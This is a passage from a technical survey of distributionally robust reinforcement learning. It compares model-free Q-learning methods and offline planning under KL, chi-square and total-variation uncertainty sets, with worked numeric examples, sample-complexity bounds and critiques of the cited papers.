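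The 2025 evaluation paper describes an infinite expected number of samples as inherent in standard multilevel Monte Carlo. That is too strong for KL balls of small radius, where choosing g between 1/2 and 3/4 makes the expected number finite. But this fix relies on the worst-case value being smooth. If it has kinks, as it does for total-variation balls, Δ² may fall only by a factor of 2 per level. Finite variance then requires g below 1/2, while a finite expected number of samples requires g above 1/2, so capping the level is the natural solution. The algorithm of Xu and colleagues also covers total-variation sets.

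Roch, Atia and Wang (2026), in *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis*, avoid relying on a contraction, because a bound based on one depends on an unknown rate of shrinkage. They use Halpern iteration, which mixes every update with the starting table Q₀:

Q_{k+1} = (1 − β_{k+1}) Q₀ + β_{k+1} T(Q_k), with β_k = k/(k + 2),

where T is the robust update without the term ḡ. The pull towards Q₀ fades as k grows. The learner doesn't need to know ḡ, since the policy's shortfall in average reward is at most the largest entry of T(Q) − Q minus the smallest.

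Their estimator of T is a weighted version of the capped estimator and has a smaller bias. For KL and chi-square sets, the method needs about SAH²/ε² samples, where the exponent on ε approaches 2 as ε shrinks. H is the range of the relative values, which measure how much better it is to start in one state than in another. The proof assumes that the process can get from any state to any other under every policy and every model in the set. This assumption limits the radius, as in the example of the broken machine.

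### Tracking the expectation from single samples

All these methods need several successors of the same state and action for one update, but a learner that acts in the real world gets only one successor and is then in a different state.

With a fixed penalty θ in place of a ball, the learner can avoid this problem by storing Y(s,a), its estimate of E_P0[exp(−V/θ)], instead of Q(s,a). One successor s′ gives an unbiased target for Y, exp(−V(s′)/θ). The learner takes the logarithm only when it needs a value, as r(s,a) − γθ log Y(s,a). With a KL ball, the planner also has to find λ, which changes whenever the values of later states change.

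Liang and colleagues handle this by learning the expectation, the dual variable and Q together at different speeds. For a chi-square ball, defined as half the average squared relative change in probability and with radius ρ, the worst-case value is

max_η { η − c √E_P0[ (η − V)₊² ] }, where c = √(1 + 2ρ),

and (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The variable η plays the part of λ. After each transition, the learner updates the entries for the state and action it has just visited.

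1. Move running averages of (η − V(s′))₊² and (η − V(s′))₊ towards the new sample, with the largest step size.
2. Move η uphill, using a slope computed from those averages, with a medium step size.
3. Move Q towards the resulting worst-case target, with the smallest step size.

After 10,000 updates, the three step sizes in one of their examples are about 0.004, 0.0006 and 0.0001. The averages therefore settle before η has moved much, and η settles before Q has. The square root acts on a long-run average instead of a single draw, so its bias disappears as the average becomes accurate. (Their formal condition prints the ordering of the step sizes backwards, but the examples have it right.)

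They prove that all the estimates converge to the correct values with probability 1, but they give no rate. Their proof is for a learner that updates every state and action at each step, and they refer to standard theory for the extension to a single trajectory. Their family of divergences includes relative entropy only in the limit as an exponent in the formula goes to infinity, so the algorithm as written can't run with a KL ball. The same idea would apply if the learner tracked the averages of exp(−V/λ) and V exp(−V/λ), but their convergence theorem doesn't cover that version.

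They tested their method on the problem of when to exercise an American put option, which has 602 states. A model-based method found the robust value with fewer than 10,000 samples, while their method needed about 100,000 and the multilevel method of Liu and coauthors needed about 10 million. However, they ran the multilevel method with g = 1/2, where the expected number of samples it draws is infinite, so the result is weak evidence about how the repaired version would perform.

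In a grid world with wind and water, the agents trained for 3 million steps with a 0.5 chance of being blown in a random direction, and were tested with chances of up to 0.9. Policies trained with an uncertainty radius of 1 did best when the chance was between 0.6 and 0.8, and those trained with a radius of 1.5 did best at 0.9. The robust policies also beat ordinary Q-learning in the training environment. No policy can beat the optimal one there, so either ordinary Q-learning had not converged or the reported return differed from the discounted return it was maximising.

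Convergence rates for this approach have been harder to get. *Accelerated Multi-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2024) derives a rate of order 1/t after t steps for chi-square sets if the equation for the dual variable is strongly monotone, which requires further assumptions about the set. A 2023 paper by Yang and coauthors gives the first rate for a method that can make each update from one simulator sample, but it is slower than the usual 1/√n.

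*Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reaches the usual rate by replacing the exact worst-case value in the equation with its small-radius approximation, the nominal mean minus √(2δ) times the standard deviation. This removes the need to find λ. The standard deviation is still nonlinear in the transition probabilities, but it depends only on the averages of V and V². The learner tracks these two averages with a larger step size and uses them to update its value table with a smaller one. Each step needs only one successor per state and action.

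They prove that √n times the error after n steps approaches a normal distribution, provided that every state has a single best action. A planner could use this result to put a confidence interval around a learned robust value, which the other methods don't offer, but would also need an estimate of the covariance, which they leave for later work.

The learner converges to the solution of the approximate equation, which differs from the exact solution by at most γδ/(1 − γ) times the range of the approximate values. More data can't close this gap, which is 0.23 for the risky action at δ = 0.1. The theory also requires γ(1 + √(2δ)) to be below 1, so with γ = 0.9 the radius δ must be below about 0.006.

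Their stock-control experiment used γ = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, which slightly violates this condition, but the method still behaved as predicted. The error fell in proportion to the number of steps raised to the power −0.49, and the theoretical 95% region contained 92.8% of 1,000 runs.

### Choosing among the methods

| Method | Successors per estimate | Equation it solves | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
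| Multilevel, g = 5/8 | Random, 5 on average | Exact KL | Finite expected samples for δ up to about p_min/2 |
| Variance-reduced | Batches of set size | Exact KL | High-probability bound for δ below p_min/24 |
| Capped multilevel | Random, with a maximum | KL, with a small bias | Finite bounds, including for average reward |
| Three time scales | One, from a single trajectory | Chi-square and related sets | Convergence without a rate |
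| Mean and variance tracking | One, from a simulator | Small-radius approximation to KL | Normal limit at rate 1/√n |

If the transition table fits in memory and a simulator is available, building the model is probably better than Q-learning, since it has better bounds and did better in the option experiment. The main reason to use Q-learning with a simulator is to save memory. The variance-reduced method then has the best theory and the best results in its own tests, although its guarantee covers only very small radii. The multilevel method is useful when an unbiased estimate matters more than a low-variance one, for example inside an algorithm that assumes unbiased inputs. For average reward, the capped version has the most developed theory.

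Wang and Zhang object that drawing a large batch for every update in effect estimates the transition probabilities, so such a method isn't model-free in the usual sense. The objection is fair with regard to samples, but these methods still save memory because they discard each batch. The objection is stronger for a learner without a simulator, which can't draw a batch at all. Of these methods, only the one with three time scales works from a single trajectory, but it uses a different uncertainty set and has no known convergence rate.

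### Deep versions

When states are continuous, as in robotics or finance, a learner almost never visits the same state twice, so a neural network has to replace the table. The uncertainty set often changes as well.

The deep version by Liang and colleagues uses a chi-square ball of radius 0.3. One network represents Q and another represents the dual variable η, so similar states share information about η. The algorithm uses two time scales instead of three, and Liang and colleagues concede that η may then miss its optimum, which would make the targets lower than intended. In two standard control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, the learned policies held up much better than those from ordinary deep Q-learning when the experimenters weakened the engines or replaced some actions with random ones.

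In *Distributionally Robust Deep Q-learning*, Lu, Sester and Zhang (2025) use a ball in the Sinkhorn distance, a Wasserstein distance with an added entropy term. They chose it partly because a KL ball requires repeated draws from the same state and action under the nominal model. The Sinkhorn formula lets the learner choose the distribution from which it draws candidate next states. Their applications include managing a portfolio based on the S&P 500 index.

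Lu and colleagues also mention a 2019 method by Smirnova and coauthors that uses relative entropy with function approximation. But it places the divergence limit on the policy, so it protects against deviations in the agent's actions but not against errors in the transition model.

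## Planning from a fixed dataset

A planner often has neither a simulator nor permission to experiment. A hospital, for example, may want a better treatment policy but can't try doubtful treatments on patients just to improve its model. It has only a fixed set of records, each listing a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. Planning from such records is known as offline reinforcement learning. The policy that produced the records, called the behaviour policy, determined which actions appear often, rarely or never.

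The bias from maximising over estimates does more harm with a fixed dataset than when the planner can keep experimenting. Suppose a state offers the safe action and ten risky ones, and each risky action appears three times in the records. If every risky action succeeds half the time, each is worth 5. The chance that at least one shows three successes is 1 − (7/8)¹⁰, or about 74%. When this happens, the planner values that action at 10 and prefers it to the safe one. A learner that could act would soon see the action fail and lower its estimate, but an offline planner cannot correct the estimate before the policy is in use.

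### Sampling error and a changed world

An uncertainty set can protect an offline planner against two errors. The frequencies in the dataset may differ from the probabilities of the process that generated the data, and that process may differ from the one the planner will face.

Suppose the records contain 100 trials of the risky action from the running example, ten of which failed. A likelihood region with the 95% chi-square radius, 0.0192, allows a failure probability of up to 0.169, which makes the action worth 8.31. A KL ball of radius 0.01 around the recorded frequencies, meant to cover changes after the records were made, gives 8.55. A planner who guards against only sampling error or only later change therefore takes the risky action. But if the true failure probability was already 0.169 during the trials, a later change of 0.01 nats can raise it to 0.224. The risky action is then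 worth 7.76, and the planner should choose the safe one.

Adding the two radii gives a ball that is too small. A KL ball of radius 0.0292 around the recorded frequencies gives 8.20, but the radius must be 0.065 for the ball to contain the combined shift. For small shifts, relative entropy grows roughly as the square of the shift, so two shifts in the same direction have a larger relative entropy when combined than the sum of their separate relative entropies.

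### What the records leave out

KL balls protect poorly against sampling error when an action has few records, because they exclude every outcome that hasn't occurred yet. After three successes in three trials, the action's worst-case value is 10 under a KL ball of any radius. The likelihood region with the chi-square radius for three trials, 0.64, allows a failure probability of up to 1 − exp(−0.64), or 47%, which gives a worst-case value of 5.27.

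That radius is only a rough guide with three trials. Under the worst distribution in the region, three successes in a row would occur about 15% of the time, so the region excludes some distributions that are reasonably consistent with the data. An exact 95% lower limit on the chance of success is 0.368, the solution of p³ = 0.05. The table compares these values with those from a simpler method that subtracts a penalty from the average. It also shows how many successes in a row it takes for each method to rank the action above the safe 8.

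| Method | Value after three successes | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| KL ball around the frequencies, any radius | 10 | 1 |
| Likelihood region, chi-square radius | 5.27 | 9 |
| Exact 95% lower limit | 3.68 | 14 |
| Average minus a penalty | 2.93 | 38 |

The penalty in the last row comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of bounded quantities is likely to differ from its mean. For values between 0 and 10 and N records, the penalty is 10 × √(log(20)/(2N)) at 95% confidence.

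An action that nobody tried is harder to handle because there are no recorded frequencies to center the ball on, so the program has to assume some transition probabilities. If it assumes that every next state is equally likely, the planner treats the action as a jump to a random state, which may be better than anything a real action can achieve.

### Why pessimism reduces the data needed

Most offline methods use pessimism, which means they lower each estimate by more when less data supports it. Pessimism makes the planner avoid actions with little data and reduces what the dataset has to cover.

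Let V(π) be the true robust value of a policy π, and let V̂(π) be the planner's pessimistic estimate. Suppose the penalties are large enough that V̂(π) ≤ V(π) for every policy. The planner picks the policy π̂ with the highest estimate. If π* is the best robust policy, then

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ V(π*) − V̂(π̂) ≤ V(π*) − V̂(π*).

The first inequality holds because the estimate for π̂ does not exceed its true value, and the second because π̂ has the highest estimate. The right-hand side depends only on how far the planner underestimates π*, so the records need to cover the states and actions that π* would visit but can contain little about bad actions. Without pessimism, every action needs good coverage, since a poorly covered action could look best by chance.

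The earliest guarantee for robust offline planning required full coverage. In *Finite-Sample Regret Bound for Distributionally Robust Offline Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proved that the error of their learned policy falls as 1/√n with n records, provided that every state-action pair appears in the data with at least some minimum probability. Records of competent work rarely meet this condition, because competent people don't take plainly bad actions.

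An ordinary penalty for sampling error is too small when the planner also wants protection against the models in a KL ball. The earlier gamble, which pays 10 but fails with probability 0.001, has a worst-case value of 7.79 in a ball of radius 1. If 1,000 records contain no failure, the plug-in estimate of that value is 10, which is 2.21 too high, but the Hoeffding penalty is only 0.39.

### A penalty on the KL-robust value

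Shi and Chi designed a larger penalty for this purpose. Their method is for problems with H steps and rewards between 0 and 1.

1. Split the records in two, and use one half to decide how many transitions to keep from the other. This removes the dependence between transitions that came from the same path.
2. For every recorded state-action pair, compute the frequency of each next state. Note the number of records N(s,a) and the smallest non-zero frequency p̂_min(s,a).
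3. Starting from the last step, compute each pair's worst-case value over the KL ball around its frequencies, using the search over λ.
4. Subtract the penalty b(s,a), and replace any negative result by zero.
5. In each state, choose the action with the highest remaining value, and go back one step.

The penalty is

b(s,a) = min{ c (H/δ) √( L / (p̂_min(s,a) N(s,a)) ), H },

where δ is the radius of the ball, c is a constant and L is a logarithmic factor. A pair with no records gets the full penalty H, so its value drops to zero. This settles the case of the untried action, at least when zero is the worst possible value.

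The penalty includes the factor p̂_min because the worst-case calculation magnifies errors in small probabilities. However, the method can compute p̂_min only from successors that appear in the records, so in the gamble the penalty is smallest when the records contain no failures. With 1,000 records and no failures, p̂_min is 1. Taking c = 1 and L ≈ 10.6, and using 10 in place of H because the values go up to 10, the penalty is 1.03, which is less than half of the actual error. If a single failure had appeared, p̂_min would be 0.001 and the penalty would be about 32 times as large before the cap.

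Shi and Chi's theorem avoids this case by requiring at least on the order of 1/(d_min p_min) episodes, where d_min is the smallest positive probability with which the behaviour policy visits a state-action pair at a given step. For the gamble, this means roughly 13,000 trials, after which the chance of having seen no failure is about two in a million. A planner with fewer records can still run the algorithm, but the guarantee doesn't apply, and the planner can't tell from the records whether a successor is missing.

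Once the data are sufficient, the penalty makes the planner very cautious. In the running example with a ball of radius 0.01, the risky action's worst-case value is 8.55. With c = 1, the planner needs about 800 million trials before it chooses that action. With a margin of 1.64 standard errors instead of the penalty, it would need only 113 trials. Much of the difference comes from the factor 1/δ. The simulator bound of Wang and colleagues has no such factor, which suggests that offline planning doesn't need it either, but their theorem assumes the same number of draws for every state-action pair, so it doesn't prove this for the offline case.

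Shi and Chi tested the algorithm with and without the penalty on a problem in which a gambler bets on a series of coin flips. The version with the penalty came closer to the best robust value, especially when data were scarce.

### Coverage under nature's models

For an ordinary offline planner, coverage depends on where the best policy goes in the process that produced the records. A robust planner also needs records from wherever nature might send that policy. Shi and Chi measure this with the coefficient

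C = max min{ d*(s,a), 1/S } / d_b(s,a),

where S is the number of states, d_b(s,a) is the probability that the behaviour policy visits the pair, and d*(s,a) is the probability that the best robust policy visits it. The maximum covers all pairs, all steps and all models in the uncertainty set. If the behaviour policy visits all pairs equally often, C is at most the number of actions. If the best robust policy would take an action that never appears in the records, C is infinite and the bound is useless.

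With a discount factor γ, the number of recorded transitions needed for an error of ε is of order

S·C / ( (1−γ)⁴ p_min δ² ε² ).

This bound has C where the simulator bound has the number of actions, so good data from a sensible policy can be more useful than the same number of uniform samples. Shi and Chi also prove a lower bound that, for a range of radii, differs from the upper bound only by powers of the horizon and logarithmic factors.

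Blanchet, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a related coefficient, the average over the data of the squared ratio d*/d_b. Suppose the behaviour policy is already the best robust policy, and one of its actions leads to a bad state with nominal probability 0.1. In the ordinary problem the coefficient is 1, the lowest possible value. A KL ball of radius 1 lets nature raise the bad state's probability to 0.689, and the coefficient becomes

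0.689²/0.1 + 0.311²/0.9 = 4.85.

If the bad state's nominal probability is 0.001, the coefficient rises to 49. What the planner does in that state then matters a great deal, yet only one record in a thousand comes from it. (Blanchet and colleagues claim that their coefficient is never larger than the square of Shi and Chi's. This holds only without the cap of 1/S. With 100 states, Shi and Chi's coefficient for the bad state with probability 0.1 is itself only 0.1.)

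The coefficient stays finite in this example because no model in a KL ball gives positive probability to a state that the nominal model rules out. A total-variation ball can include a model that reaches a state the behaviour policy never visits, which makes the coefficient infinite. Restricting KL balls to states the nominal model allows makes them unreliable with three records, but it also keeps their coverage requirement achievable when there are many records.

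### Double pessimism

Blanchet and colleagues handle the two errors with two nested minimisations. The planner uses the records to build a confidence region 𝒫̂ for the process that produced them, and chooses the policy with the highest value of

min_{P ∈ 𝒫̂} min_{P′ ∈ ball(P)} V^π_{P′}.

The outer minimum accounts for sampling error, and the inner minimum accounts for changes in the environment since the data were collected. The calculation that lowered the risky action's value from 9 to 7.76 had this form.

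The confidence region also closes the gap that the KL ball leaves. It consists of all models P whose squared distance from the estimated model, averaged over the records, is below a limit, where the distance is the sum of absolute changes in probability for the recorded state and action. An action without records adds nothing to the average, so nature can choose any outcome for it. The distance is never more than 2, so an action with three records adds at most 3 × 4 = 12 to the total before averaging. Even with only two states, two actions and 1,000 episodes, the limit on that total is about 110 times a constant. Unless the constant is small, nature can therefore still choose the worst outcome for an action whose three records are all successes.

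The drawback is computational, because a single limit on the average links the errors in different states. The region is therefore not rectangular, and the robust Bellman update doesn't apply to the combined problem. The theorems give the number of records needed but not a fast way to find the policy.

For KL balls, the error bound also contains the factor exp(H/λ_min)/δ, where λ_min is a lower limit on the multiplier λ. With H = 20 and λ_min = 5, the exponential is 55, so the planner needs about 3,000 times as many records as it would without it. Blanchet and colleagues say that Shi and Chi's techniques would replace the exponential with factors of 1/p_min and 1/d_min when the states fit in a table. With infinitely many states, those two factors can grow without limit because the smallest probabilities can be arbitrarily close to zero. Blanchet and colleagues leave open whether any bound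 for KL balls can avoid all three factors in such problems.

The framework covers processes that earlier robust methods couldn't handle, including those whose transition model is a neural network. Another example is a process whose state consists of several variables, such as the condition of each machine in a factory, where each variable depends on only a few others. Each variable then has its own relative-entropy ball, and the planner can estimate the variable's transitions from all the records in which those few variables had the same values.

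### Linear features

Ma and coauthors had already gone beyond tables in 2022 with a linear model. Each state-action pair has d known features φ_1, …, φ_d, and the transition probabilities are a weighted mixture of d unknown distributions:

P0(s′|s,a) = Σ_i φ_i(s,a) ν_i(s′).

Nature can distort each ν_i within its own KL ball. As in the factor model of Goyal and Grand-Clément, the worst-case next value is a weighted sum of d worst cases, one for each ν_i. Because the expectation of exp(−V(s′)/λ) is linear in the features, the planner can regress the observed values of exp(−V(s′)/λ) on φ(s,a), and the coefficients estimate the expectation under each ν_i. The planner then adds pessimism by penalizing features that the dataset covers poorly.

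Coverage now means that the records vary enough in each feature that the best policy uses. A state can be missing from the records without causing harm if its features appear there. But the method depends on the linear model being right, and varying each ν_i within a KL ball produces only other mixtures with the same weights.

Ma and coauthors' bound has the same exponential dependence on the horizon, and it also requires a positive lower limit on the multiplier λ. Blanchet and colleagues call this a mild regularity condition, but *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linearly Structured f-Divergence Regularization* (2024) objects that it is hard to check. This seems right, because λ depends on the unknown transition probabilities and on the values of later states. Taken literally, the condition fails when an action's outcome is certain, because λ is then zero, but that case is easy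 to treat separately.

That paper replaces the ball with a fixed penalty, which for relative entropy is θ per nat, so it needs no assumption about λ. The sampling error in the logarithm can still grow by a factor of up to exp(R/θ), where R is the range of next-state values. But the planner chooses θ and can estimate R, so it can estimate this factor in advance. With R = 10, the factor is at most about 2.7 for θ = 10 and about 150 for θ = 2.

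A fixed penalty on relative entropy doesn't help with unseen outcomes. After three successes and no failures, the exponential certainty equivalent of the risky action is 10 at every θ, the same value the ball gave. The algorithm therefore still subtracts a term that depends on how well the data cover the features.

Two other papers on linear models use total-variation sets instead of relative-entropy sets: *Minimax Optimal and Computationally Efficient Algorithms for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and *Sample Complexity of Offline Distributionally Robust Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Shi and Chi, 2024). Wang, Shi and Chi improve on earlier bounds by a factor of at least d.

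### The uncertainty set as the pessimism

The planner can also drop the separate penalty and let the uncertainty set cover sampling error. In *Bridging Distributionally Robust Learning and Offline RL*, Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2023) run ordinary robust value iteration but give each state-action pair its own radius, which shrinks as the number of records for that pair grows. They do this for total-variation, Wasserstein, chi-square and KL sets.

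For KL sets they first smooth the counts by adding one imaginary record of every next state, as a Dirichlet prior with every α_i equal to 2 would. The nominal probability of next state s′ becomes

( N(s,a,s′) + 1 ) / ( N(s,a) + S ).

The radius is the smaller of log S and

K S log(S²A/η) log(N) / N(s,a),

where K is a constant, A is the number of actions, η is the allowed probability of failure and N is the total number of records.

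The cap of log S has a precise purpose. If an action has no records, its smoothed distribution gives each state a probability of 1/S, and a ball of radius log S around that distribution contains every possible distribution. The planner then values the action at the worst state in the problem. (As printed, the formula multiplies the second expression by zero when there are no records, which would make the radius zero. The proof needs the maximum radius there.)

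In the running example with three successes and no failures, the smoothed probability of failure is 1/5. If the cap applies, the radius is log 2 = 0.693, the worst-case failure probability is 0.747, and the action is worth about 2.5. Without smoothing, the KL ball gave a value of 10, so smoothing changes the decision from taking the action to avoiding it.

Smoothing can also distort the nominal model badly when there are many states. Suppose there are 100 states and 50 records of an action, 45 leading to a good state and five to a bad one. The smoothed model then assigns about 65% of the probability to states that never followed the action in the data.

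The theoretical radius is also large. Suppose K = 1, with two states, two actions, η = 0.05 and 10,000 records in total. If one in ten records of the risky action is a failure, the planner needs about 2,100 records of that action before it chooses it over the safe one. Under the chi-square rule it needed 44, although that rule doesn't correct for having several balls.

For an error of ε, the method needs on the order of S²C/((1−γ)⁴ε²) records, where C is now the largest ratio of the best policy's visits to the behaviour policy's visits in the original process. This is S/(1−γ) times the best possible rate, or 1,000 times with 100 states and γ = 0.9. Panaganti and colleagues think a finer analysis would reduce this factor. Wang and coauthors published a similar method in 2023 with a bound smaller by a factor of S, but Panaganti and colleagues traced the difference to a misuse of Hoeffding's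 inequality.

The bound doesn't contain p_min, even for KL sets, because Panaganti and colleagues want a policy that does well in the process that produced the data, and they use the worst case only to find it. As the data grow, the radii shrink to zero and the method becomes ordinary, non-robust planning. A planner who is also concerned that the process may change has to add a second allowance for uncertainty that stays fixed as the data grow.

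The experiments used FrozenLake, a grid with 16 squares and four actions where an agent must cross slippery ice without falling into a hole. In one dataset, the behaviour policy took the optimal action half the time and a random action otherwise, so most state-action pairs had few records or none. Ordinary value iteration on the recorded frequencies did not find the best policy even with 100,000 samples, while the robust method found it with about 4,000. The robust method did better than one leading method that subtracts a penalty and slightly worse than another. Ordinary value iteration probably failed because it treated untried actions as jumps to random squares, some of them close to the goal.

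When every state-action pair had the same number of records, ordinary value iteration needed the fewest samples to find the best policy, followed by the robust method and then the two penalty methods. The penalty methods needed their constants tuned, while the robust method used the radius given by the theory. These tests used total-variation sets, so they aren't evidence that KL sets work equally well. The behaviour policy was also unusually helpful, since it took the optimal action 62.5% of the time, including the times it picked that action at random.

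### What the guarantees need from the records

A planner can't check the coverage condition from the records alone, because the coefficient depends on the best robust policy and the true transition probabilities, which are both unknown. Even if the condition fails, the pessimistic value is a valid lower bound on the chosen policy's robust value as long as the confidence region contains the process that produced the records. Poor coverage only means that a much better policy may exist. If a firm's current policy earns more than this lower bound, the firm has good reason to keep that policy.

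The theorems also assume that the recorded state contains everything that influenced both the choice of action and its outcome. Suppose doctors gave a risky treatment only to strong patients, who recover 95% of the time, and didn't record strength. If half of all patients are weak and only 50% of those recover, the treatment succeeds 72.5% of the time when everyone receives it. With the payoffs of the running example, it is worth 7.25, not the 9.5 estimated from the records. With more records from the same doctors, the estimated success rate would stay near 95% while the count-based penalties shrank towards zero. A KL ball would need a radius of about 0.27 to include the true success rate, and Shi and Chi leave the choice of radius to the user.

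Neither a KL ball nor a count-based penalty protects against a kind of failure that occurs only after deployment. Suppose 10,000 records of the risky action show failures in one trial out of ten, and after deployment the action also causes a crash worth −100 in 2% of cases. Its value falls from 9 to 6.82, but the Hoeffding penalty for 10,000 records is only 0.12. *Upper and Lower Bounds for Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this problem support shift. It studies total-variation sets and a learner that can still experiment in the original environment. It finds that even this learner fails in general when the deployment environment leads to states that the original one never produces.
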